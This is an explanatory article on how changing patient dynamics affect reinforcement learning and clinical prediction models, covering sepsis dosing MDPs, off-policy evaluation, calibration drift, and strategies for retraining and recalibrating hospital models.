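# Reinforcement learning in medicine when patient dynamics change over time

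## How patient care breaks the assumption of fixed dynamics

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions, where each action affects both the immediate result and the situation in which the next decision is made. Much of medicine has this form. Clinicians in intensive care adjust drugs every few hours, people with diabetes dose insulin several times a day, and health apps have to choose when a reminder is worth the interruption. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews applications from sepsis and mechanical ventilation to mobile health and hospital staffing, and finds most of them still far from routine use.

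Most RL methods assume that the system they act on has fixed dynamics. In medicine, this means that a patient in a given condition responds to a given treatment in the same way, on average, whether the treatment comes on the first day or the tenth, in 2010 or in 2025. But patients accumulate side effects and tire of reminders, viruses mutate, and hospitals change their equipment and protocols. How much harm these changes do depends on what kind they are and on where the assumption enters the mathematics.

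### A sepsis patient as a Markov decision process

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Clinicians support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) set up dosing as an RL problem using the records of 19,275 intensive care patients, with a decision every four hours. The *state* $s$ summarises the patient's condition at each decision using 47 features, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* $a$ is one of 25 combinations of five fluid dose levels and five vasopressor dose levels. The *reward* $r$ is zero until the last decision, then positive if the patient survives and negative if they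 die.

The *transition function* $P(s' \mid s,a)$, also called the *dynamics*, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The states, actions, transition function and reward function make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An *episode* is one complete run of decisions, here one intensive care stay. An MDP can also model the treatment of slower diseases. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a proof-of-concept trial whose treatment model is an MDP.

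A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in every state. Its *Q-function* is the expected total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}R_{t+k}\;\middle|\;S_t=s,\,A_t=a\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. For the sepsis patient, $Q^{\pi}(s,\text{high fluid})$ scores the expected outcome of a large fluid dose now with $\pi$ in charge for the rest of the stay. The best achievable Q-function, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

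$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(S_{t+1},a')\;\middle|\;S_t=s,\,A_t=a\right]$$

The value of an action, $Q^*$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Knowing $Q^*$ is enough to find the best policy, which picks the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state.

*Online RL* learns from the results of its own actions while its policy is in use, whereas *offline RL* learns from recorded data without trying actions itself. Medicine mostly uses offline RL because experimenting on very sick patients is unacceptable. The recorded data come from a *behaviour policy*, which is usually the clinicians' own practice.

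### Where Q-learning needs the dynamics to stand still

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, write the assumption of *stationarity* as two conditions:

$$S_{t+1}=F(S_t,A_t,\varepsilon_t),\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[R_t\mid A_t,\bar S_t\right]=r(A_t,S_t)$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $\bar S_t$ is everything observed up to time $t$. Neither $F$, which fixes the transition probabilities, nor $r$ has a subscript $t$, so the same transition and reward functions apply at all times. *Drift* is any departure from this. Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, explicitly list fixed transition and reward functions as one of the two assumptions behind classical RL, the other being bounded rewards. In the standard discounted problem, the two assumptions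 together guarantee that some fixed policy is optimal, so an algorithm can search for a single policy to use at all times.

(An episode with a fixed end complicates this slightly. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, note that the best policy then generally varies with the time remaining, even under fixed dynamics. A treatment rule that changes over a hospital stay is therefore no proof of drift.)

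Q-learning, one of the most popular RL algorithms, estimates $Q^*$ from recorded steps $(s,a,r,s')$. After each step it moves its current estimate a little, by a step size $\alpha$, towards what the Bellman equation demands:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The Q-learning update ignores when a step occurred, which matters in two places. First, every visit to the same state and action adjusts the same number, so responses from hour 4 and hour 60 are averaged together, as are responses from different years. Second, the term with the maximum uses the same table to value the future. Under drift, the correct equation has $Q_t$ on the left and $Q_{t+1}$ on the right, with a different function at every time, and in general no single table can satisfy all of these equations. Padakandla and colleagues point out that Q-learning keeps updating one set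 of values when the environment changes and has no mechanism for detecting the change. An online learner gradually overwrites the old policy with a new one, while an offline learner, trained on all periods together, learns a blend that may suit none of them.

Researchers still have a good reason to assume fixed dynamics, because doing so can give much more accurate estimates from the same data. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived the smallest error that any well-behaved estimate of a policy's value can reach from $N$ patients followed for $T$ steps each. With fixed dynamics, the mean squared error can shrink like $1/(NT)$, provided that the records cover what the new policy would do and the process does not get stuck in one region of states. If the dynamics may differ at every step, the error shrinks only like $1/N$. For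 500 patients with 100 decisions each, $NT$ is 50,000, while $N$ is only 500. Over long horizons, estimation with time-varying dynamics is also feasible only for policies close to the behaviour policy.

A *dynamic treatment regime* is a sequence of treatment rules, one for each stage of care. Because the rules are separate, most work on these regimes can allow each stage its own dynamics. As Li and colleagues observe, this requires many patients, and the methods become ineffective once the number of stages grows large.

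### Two ways to evaluate a policy from old records

Before anyone tries a learned policy on patients, its developers want to know how well it would do. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from data that another policy produced. Its basic tool is importance sampling, which reweights past patients so that they resemble patients treated under the new policy. Following Gottesman and colleagues, let $\pi_b$ be the behaviour policy, $\pi_e$ the policy under evaluation and $R_n$ the total reward of patient $n$:

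$$\hat V^{\pi_e}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t^n\mid s_t^n)}{\pi_b(a_t^n\mid s_t^n)}$$

A patient whose clinicians acted as the new policy would have gets a large weight. If the new policy always recommends exactly one action, the patient's weight drops to zero as soon as the clinicians deviate from it once.

The estimator is unbiased as long as the clinicians sometimes took every action the new policy calls for and the recorded state contains whatever guided them, but its variance is high. If clinicians have an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the new policy at each decision, about one patient in 8,192 matches it over 13 decisions, the average length of stay in the sepsis data. That leaves two or three usable patients out of 19,275. The estimator can fail even on short sequences. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, modelled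 only two decision phases after a stroke, yet importance sampling left an effective sample of 0.21%, equivalent to about 94 of 44,894 patients, partly because some drug choices were 35 times as common as others. Weighted importance sampling reduces the variance but introduces some bias. Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance by weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it.

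Fitted Q-evaluation takes another route, regression. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as a simple procedure, here in terms of rewards where they used costs:

1. Start with an arbitrary function $Q_0$.
2. For each recorded step $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$, compute a target $y_i=r_i+\gamma\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',\pi_e(s_i'))$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts $y_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$, and call the result $Q_k$.
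4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then average the final $Q$ over the patients' starting states, using the action that $\pi_e$ picks in each.

Fitted Q-evaluation differs from fitted Q-iteration, its counterpart for learning a policy, only in step 2, where fitted Q-iteration takes the maximum over actions and fitted Q-evaluation uses the action of the policy being tested. Because it uses every recorded step, its variance is far lower than that of importance sampling, but a poor regression model biases the estimate. It is still clearly better than taking a policy's value directly from the Q-function that produced the policy. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that those direct values were 5 to 131 times larger than the fitted Q-evaluation estimates. Neither fitted Q-evaluation nor importance sampling corrects for hidden confounding, in which clinicians act on information missing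 from the record.

Drift affects importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation differently. Transition probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weights, so they cancel, even if they differ from patient to patient. Importance sampling therefore remains correct under drift, but it estimates the policy's average value over the period of the records, which may differ from its value for future patients. Fitted Q-evaluation has the same limitation. Its regression also pools steps from all times into one Q-function, so unless time is an input, its estimate can be wrong even for the recorded period.

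### A prompt that stops working

An invented example shows the size of the error. An app sends an activity prompt on a random half of all days. For 20 weeks a prompt adds 300 steps to the day. For the next 6 weeks it removes 200, perhaps because the user has begun to resent it. Pooling all 26 weeks gives an average effect of

$$\frac{20\times 300+6\times(-200)}{26}=\frac{4800}{26}\approx +185\ \text{steps a day.}$$

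So a learner that pools the data keeps sending the prompt in week 27, when each one costs the user 200 steps. Had the app prompted every day through the 6 bad weeks, it would have lost 6 × 7 × 200 = 8,400 steps against a policy that stopped in time. (Theorists call this kind of gap, measured against the best policy for each moment, dynamic regret.)

Waiting for more data corrects the mistake very slowly. If prompts keep doing the same harm, the pooled effect stays positive until week 50, when 30 bad weeks have cancelled the 20 good ones. Discarding old data works faster. In week 27, an estimate from only the latest weeks has the right sign if the window is shorter than 10 weeks, because a 10-week window would contain 4 good weeks and 6 bad ones, which cancel exactly. But a 6-week window holds less than a quarter of the data, which roughly doubles the standard error, and in practice nobody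 knows beforehand how long the window should be.

The usual checks would miss the problem. Importance sampling over the full 26 weeks would estimate that always prompting yields 185 more steps a day than never prompting, which is accurate for the past. Testing on a random fifth of the days, held out from training, would confirm the figure because those days come from the same mix of good and bad weeks. Zhao recommends splitting records by date because random splits conceal drift. Training on the first 20 weeks and testing on the last 6 would reveal the reversal.

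### Cause, timing and shape

The right response depends on why the prompt stopped helping, which the example leaves open. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *passive* non-stationarity, which comes from outside factors, from *active* non-stationarity, which comes from earlier actions. If winter weather made the prompts annoying, the drift is passive, and the app can adjust to the season. If the prompts wore the user out, as Li and colleagues fear for the young doctors of the Intern Health Study, the drift is active, and the better policy may be to send fewer prompts from the start.

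Chandak and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy robot that earns 10 a day by running and 8 by walking, where running wears out the motors and lowers all later earnings. Suppose each day of running lowers them by 5%. After five such days, running earns 7.7, less than an undamaged robot would earn by walking. A method built for passive drift misses this effect. It selects running every day because running earns more than walking on any single day, and it treats the falling returns as external change. External change and change caused by actions can also occur together. As a healthcare example of this hybrid change, Chandak and colleagues give treatment records that span decades, which reflect both new infrastructure and a population whose health earlier treatments have altered.

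Drift can also occur within one course of treatment or between earlier and later patients. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes these time scales with the notation $P_h^m$ and $r_h^m$, where $h$ counts steps within an episode and $m$ counts episodes. An example of change along $h$ is a sepsis patient who has already received litres of fluid and faces a growing risk of fluid in the lungs, so one more dose does less good at hour 60 than at hour 4, even with the same vital signs. Change along $m$ can affect digital health studies. Gazi and colleagues observe that society and digital health technology shift within a few years, so the link between an app's message and a person's behaviour may have changed since the previous study.

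*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the two usual forms of change. In piecewise change, the dynamics stay constant between *change points*, where they jump. In gradual change, no transition probability or reward moves by more than $C\,|t-t'|$ between times $t$ and $t'$, for some constant $C$. The COVID-19 pandemic had both. *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of emergency vaccine authorisation, which changed the course of infection rather suddenly for the groups first in line. The protection from those vaccines, however, faded slowly. Learning requires some restriction of this kind, because if the dynamics could change arbitrarily at any moment, past data would carry no information about the future.

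*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) classifies drift partly by what evidence of it a learner can observe. This distinction is useful in medicine, where some changes, such as a new guideline, are announced and dated, while others, such as a user's growing boredom, appear only as a gradual decline in outcomes. A learner's success with announced changes is little evidence that it can handle unannounced ones.

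### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Many things can change in a hospital without changing the best treatment. Li and colleagues distinguish these from changes that can alter it by asking what $Q^*$ depends on. It depends on the transition and reward functions, but not on the mix of patient states or the behaviour policy, because $Q^*(s,a)$ is already conditional on the state and the action. If a hospital begins to admit sicker patients, more patients will die and the average value of any policy will fall, but the best dose for a patient in a given state will stay the same.

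The stroke registry that Rhee analysed shows a change of the second sort. In 2018 the Korean Stroke Society updated its guideline, which standardised how doctors prescribe drugs against blood clots. By itself, this changed which drugs patients received but not how a patient responds to a given drug. Rhee still restricted the main analysis to later admissions, which left 44,894 of 129,033 patients. That is a large loss of data, but it is defensible because importance sampling divides by the behaviour policy's probabilities, and a single estimate of $\pi_b$ fitted across both periods would describe neither.

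The separation is less clear in data than in theory. Estimates are poor for states that have become rare, so a shift in the patient mix can make a learned policy worse without changing $Q^*$. Conversely, a change in rewards or dynamics can leave the best action unchanged. If better nursing improves the outcome of every treatment by the same amount, $Q^*$ rises everywhere but the ranking of treatments stays the same. The whole argument also depends on the state including everything relevant.

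### Unrecorded variables that look like drift

It seldom does. Suppose the response to treatment depends on an unrecorded trait $u$, such as insulin sensitivity. Such a trait is a *hidden patient parameter*. What an analyst can estimate from the records is an average over it:

$$P_t(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{u}P(s'\mid s,a,u)\,\Pr\nolimits_t(u\mid s,a)$$

The first factor under the sum has no time index, so each kind of patient responds the same way over time. The second factor can change, which changes the left side. Suppose that in a hypothetical clinic, a dose brings glucose into range in 80% of insulin-sensitive patients and 40% of resistant ones. If sensitive patients go from three quarters of the clinic's population to one quarter, the apparent success rate drops from 70% to 50%, although no patient's biology has changed. This shift in patient mix would not affect the dynamics if the state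 were complete, but it does when the state omits insulin sensitivity. A change in clinical practice can also alter the dynamics if doctors choose treatments partly based on $u$. This is one way that changing practice can be mistaken for a treatment effect, as Zhao warns.

Hu and colleagues separate differences between people from changes over time by indexing the transition function by both subject and time, as $p_{i,t}$ for subject $i$ at time $t$. If the function varies only with $i$, each person needs a separate policy, which can stay fixed. If it varies only with $t$, everyone can share one policy, but that policy has to change over time. If it varies with both, the best policy depends on the person and on that person's history. An analyst who looks only at a clinic's averages can easily mistake differences between people for changes over time.

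One remedy is to put more history into the state. Gazi and colleagues note that taking the entire history as the state always restores the Markov property, and a patient's past responses reveal a good deal about unmeasured traits. But thirteen decisions among 25 treatments allow about $1.5\times10^{18}$ treatment sequences, even without laboratory values, so practical systems use a summary. The choice of summary affects which treatments the policy recommends. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained sepsis policies on 7,956 patients with and without the cumulative dose of earlier treatment in the state. Leaving it out, as three earlier sepsis studies had done, raised the recommended vasopressor dosing 1.6 to 1.8 times and fluid dosing 1.7 to 3.1 times, and the resulting policy gave vasopressors at every time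 point. Their explanation is that the harm of too much treatment builds up over a stay, and that clinicians hold back in patients who have already had a lot. Without the cumulative dose, the algorithm cannot connect the harm to the treatment that caused it.

The other remedy is to add time itself to the state. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* shows that this always works formally, because the transition function $p(\hat s'\mid\hat s,a)$ for the enlarged state $\hat s=(s,t)$ no longer changes. Whether it helps in practice depends on how $t$ is measured. Hours since admission recur in every patient, so a learner can estimate the dynamics at hour 60 from past patients. Calendar dates never recur, so the enlarged model cannot predict what happens on future dates without a further assumption about how the dynamics evolve. In the prompt example, adding the week of use to the state solves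 the problem for later users if the reversal comes from roughly 20 weeks of prompting, but does not help if it came from something that happened that autumn.

### Policy stability

If a hospital retrains its policy on newer records and the recommendations change, the cause may be drift, or it may be that the learning procedure returns a different answer nearly every time. *Policy stability* is the degree to which retraining on similar data leaves the recommended actions unchanged, and it has been low in published sepsis work. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the clusters as states and learned a policy. They then repeated the process four times with the same data and method, changing only the random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatment choices, and with 200 clusters the agreement fell to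 14%. Lu and colleagues found the same problem with deep neural networks. Different random seeds produced policies with clearly different vasopressor dosing but similar estimated values, so the evaluation gave no grounds for preferring one.

Theorists have a stricter version of the idea. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) adopts a definition under which an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is $\rho$-replicable if, for two fresh samples $S_1$ and $S_2$ from the same source and the same internal random numbers $\xi$,

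$$\Pr\left[\mathcal{A}(S_1;\xi)\neq\mathcal{A}(S_2;\xi)\right]\le\rho.$$

This requires identical output, though a clinician might accept 95% agreement. It also holds fixed the same randomness that Gottesman and colleagues varied. Ordinary algorithms fail to meet this standard even on tiny problems. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a standard form of Q-learning on a small grid produced one policy that headed mostly for the left goal and another that headed mostly for the right.

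When training gives unstable results, drift is hard to detect by comparing policies alone. If two policies trained on the same years agree on only a quarter of treatment choices, then the same level of agreement between a 2012 policy and a 2020 policy is no evidence that medicine changed in between. The baseline should be the disagreement between policies trained on separate samples from the same period, and only disagreement beyond that baseline can count as evidence of drift.

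## Measured changes in patients, treatments and hospitals

Researchers can avoid the instability of retrained policies by measuring patients directly or by testing a fixed prediction model on later patients. Any change in the model's accuracy beyond chance then comes from the patients, their care or how the hospital records both.

### Insulin needs and drug tolerance

Insulin sensitivity determines how much glucose the body clears at a given insulin concentration. Pretty, Le Compte and colleagues (2012), in *Variability of insulin sensitivity during the first 4 days of critical illness*, estimated it hour by hour for 164 patients in a New Zealand intensive care unit by fitting a model of the glucose-insulin system to each patient's blood glucose readings, insulin doses and nutrition. Median sensitivity was 34% higher on the second day than on the first. It rose 42% from the first six hours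 to the next six and another 28% in the six hours after that, then levelled off. These two increases compound to about 80%, so, all else equal, the same insulin concentration would clear about 80% more glucose at hour 15 than at hour 3. A dose that barely lowered blood sugar on arrival could therefore make it dangerously low half a day later.

Pretty and colleagues attribute the rise to stress hormones, which surge at the onset of critical illness and decline over the next 12 to 48 hours. Adding time since admission to the state would capture the average rise, but not every patient follows the average. In 28% of patients, sensitivity was no higher on the second day than on the first. (The estimates also absorb errors of the bedside glucose meter and anything the model leaves out, although estimates of this form correlate above 0.9 with the standard laboratory test.)

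Outside intensive care, insulin needs vary at least as much. *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements* followed 55 adults with type 1 diabetes, whose pancreases make little or no insulin. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of their hourly needs at night exceeded 63% in every participant. *Coming of age*, a review of automated insulin delivery, gives lower averages for variation within one person, 30% overnight and 20% during waking hours. It also reports that needs can range from a third of the planned dose to three times as much, even without illness. The symposium report *Islet cells in human type 1 diabetes* gives a coefficient of variation for whole-day needs of up to 46% in children aged one to six and about 36% in teenagers and young adults.

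Only some of this variation is drift. If a person's needs vary randomly around a steady mean, that variation belongs to the noise term $\varepsilon_t$ and the dynamics are fixed. *Trends in total daily dose and variability of insulin requirements* reports that children and adolescents needed more than twice as much insulin four years after diagnosis as at the start. A dosing policy has to account for both random variation and trends like this one, but only trends make old data misleading.

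With some drugs, the treatment itself causes the change. Patients on opioids develop tolerance, so they need larger doses for the same relief. According to *Pharmacological Strategies for Decreasing Opioid Therapy and Management of Side Effects*, 16% of mechanically ventilated children in one multicentre study needed twice their opioid dose after 7 days, and 20% after 14 days. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* reports that preterm infants begin to develop tolerance to continuous fentanyl, a strong opioid, after the third day. This is active non-stationarity on a scale of days. Dose records measure tolerance only roughly, because a child may also need more of the drug when the illness gets worse.

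Two studies of vasopressors show that patients respond differently, but neither tracks how one patient's response changes over the days of an illness. A conference abstract in *41st International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2022) reports that 86 changes of norepinephrine dose in 29 patients had highly variable effects on blood pressure. In *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock*, 79% of patients responded to a second vasopressor, meaning that their norepinephrine requirement was no higher two hours later. Obese patients and those with high blood lactate responded less often.

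Diseases can also change, and unevenly. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined 431,017 stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Mortality from sepsis caused by the COVID-19 virus fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study to 14.9% in the last, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5% throughout. A sepsis model whose state left out the type of infection would have shown a gradual improvement in sepsis as a whole, although the change was almost entirely in COVID-19 sepsis.

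### Kidney injury and heart surgery models on later patients

Studies of prediction models cover longer periods and assess both discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, or c-statistic, which is the probability that a random patient who had the event received a higher predicted risk than a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is how well the predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event.

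*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. Discrimination remained stable, but all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, reports c-statistics of around 0.75 for these models. The incidence of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients were older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. This fall accounted for much of the overestimation. Changes in how strongly each predictor was linked to the outcome coincided with differences between the models.

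Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. EuroSCORE's overestimate of mortality therefore grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, but its c-statistic showed no systematic decline. Patients with the same recorded risk factors had become less likely to die. If only the mix of patients had changed and the score captured everything relevant, observed mortality would have risen along with the predictions. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare may have reduced the danger and also made surgeons willing to operate on riskier patients.

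No type of model seems immune to calibration drift. In the kidney injury data, overprediction stayed small for random forests and neural networks but grew for regression models. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found broadly the same for death within 30 days of admission. But in a readmission study described in *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, logistic regression stayed well calibrated on later data, while random forests and boosted trees gave predictions that were too extreme.

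### New record software in a Boston hospital

Falling mortality is a change in patients or their care, but some drift comes from the database. RL researchers have learned sepsis policies from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital covering 2001 to 2012. To protect privacy, MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random offset, so most studies cannot test on later years. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the true years for 21,877 stays and predicted death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data.

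In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, and nearly every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. A model that used the raw codes as inputs therefore stopped receiving heart rate under the old code that year, and the new code was an unknown variable. Nestor and colleagues had experts group the 181 raw items into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart rate codes fed one variable. The table gives the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year, 2003, to any later year. The models were retrained every year on all earlier data, and the last two in the table are recurrent neural networks.

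| Model | Largest AUROC fall, raw codes | Largest AUROC fall, grouped concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The difference between the columns roughly measures how much of the performance loss came from changes in record-keeping. For the random forest, that was 0.23 of the 0.29 lost. Yearly retraining did little to improve the other raw-code models quickly. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. Models using the grouped concepts performed nearly as well with one year of training data as with ten.

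The usual random split would have hidden most of this drop in performance. With raw codes, the random forest's AUROC was 0.82 on a random split but averaged 0.76 on future years. With grouped concepts, it was 0.86 on a random split and averaged 0.85 on future years.

Changes in measurement do not always matter this much, and it is hard to predict which ones will. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version, and the researchers found no shift in the data as a result. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, which did shift the data, and the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory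 disease fell by 0.12. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples in which new measurement procedures harmed calibration, but *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* cites a study in which models still worked after large changes in coding and practice.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

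A well-known case of sudden drift in a deployed model is the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial system that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

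Cancelled operations explain part of this, since the patients who stayed in hospital were sicker on average. But losing healthier patients would have raised only the share of patients with alerts, not the number of alerts, so the extra 410 alerts a day came from new or sicker patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we don't know whether these alerts were false. The model may have been ranking patients as well as before, in hospitals that were full of very ill people.

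Two German hospitals had no such surge in alerts during the pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on the hospitals' earlier records and tested them on data up to 2021. AUROCs did not differ significantly between years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The shift made no detectable difference to net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alerts against false ones at the thresholds doctors would use. Training the models on each hospital's own data may have helped keep them stable, and the pandemic probably affected a specialist heart and diabetes centre differently from a general hospital in New York.

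### Retraining, recalibration and doing nothing

The mildest way to update a model is to recalibrate it. If $p$ is the old predicted risk, logistic recalibration fits a new risk $p'$ to recent patients with only two parameters:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even simpler version fixes $\beta_1=1$ and adjusts only $\beta_0$, which shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. As long as $\beta_1$ is positive, recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, so it can correct the predicted risks but cannot improve the AUROC. Refitting the whole model can do both, but it requires estimating many more parameters.

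Adjusting two parameters is often enough to update a prediction model, because calibration is usually what fails. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any updating beat none, but complete refitting never beat recalibration and often needed far more data to match it. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* found similar AUROCs for all methods of updating a survival model for hospitalised COVID-19 patients. Each method reduced the average calibration error by about 0.1, and adjusting $\beta_0$ alone did almost as well as full recalibration.

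Full retraining can still help over a longer period. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted. They then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model kept a mean AUROC of 0.875, slightly above its training value, but misjudged the number of beds needed by an average of 7.4 a day. Retraining reduced that error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, and retraining every quarter was no better than every half-year. The error still grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues point out that each retraining used all earlier data, so recent changes carried little weight. The app that kept sending its prompt had a more severe form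 of the same problem.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that the model benefited from more frequent retraining. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was 0.031 with weekly updates and 0.052 without updates.

A hospital can update its model when it detects drift instead of on a fixed schedule. Subasri and colleagues compared the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for a reference group and updated the model when the two distributions differed. This check doesn't require waiting for outcomes. It found no shift across the pandemic period as a whole, but it found one in April 2020 when applied to two-week windows. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals, but longer training made the model forget what it had learned from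 older data. Subasri and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the frozen model during the pandemic. This is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the frozen model would have scored at most 0.56, when guessing scores 0.5.

Checks of this kind detect changes in which patients arrive and what their records contain. If patients with the same records start to respond differently to treatment, the model's outputs stay the same and the check misses the change, even when it should alter the policy. The check can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in the patient mix.

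Updating a model can also fail to improve it or make it worse. In simulations for *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating worsened calibration when the event rate was constant, because the updates fit noise. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found that a newer score and a flexible refit could both do worse than simpler choices when the recent data contained few events. *Predicting tigecycline-related adverse events in infected patients* found no significant gain from rebuilding two models of side effects from the antibiotic tigecycline with newer data, though a modest gain could easily have gone undetected in the test samples of 380 and 114 patients.

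The largest recent study, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed models that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using 1.74 million operations in Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2023. A drift detector triggered recalibration twice for the mortality model, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. Calibration recovered in all three. But the readmission model's sensitivity, the share of readmitted patients that it flagged, had been improving without updates, and the updates pushed it below its starting level. Recalibrating the pneumonia model helped men more than women, who accounted for 9% of operations. In later years, the calibration gap between the sexes was wider in the recalibrated model than in the one that was never updated.

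Many hospitals would not notice a loss of calibration. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had assessed calibration for only 32% of them.

### Accurate predictions and wrong treatments

All these models predict what will happen to a patient under the care that doctors currently give. A treatment policy needs to know what would happen under each alternative. The two are related by

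$$\Pr\nolimits_t(Y=1\mid s)=\sum_a \pi_{b,t}(a\mid s)\,\Pr\nolimits_t(Y=1\mid s,a),$$

where $Y=1$ means that the patient dies and $\pi_{b,t}$ is the clinicians' practice at time $t$. A predictor estimates the left side. The best treatment depends on comparing the terms $\Pr_t(Y=1\mid s,a)$ on the right, and a sum can change while the ranking of its parts does not, or stay constant while the ranking reverses.

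The Boston software change shows how a predictor can fail while the best treatment stays the same. The random forest's AUROC fell by up to 0.29, but giving heart rate a new item number did not change how patients responded to drugs. A policy that took raw codes as inputs would have needed repair, but the repair would not have required new medical knowledge.

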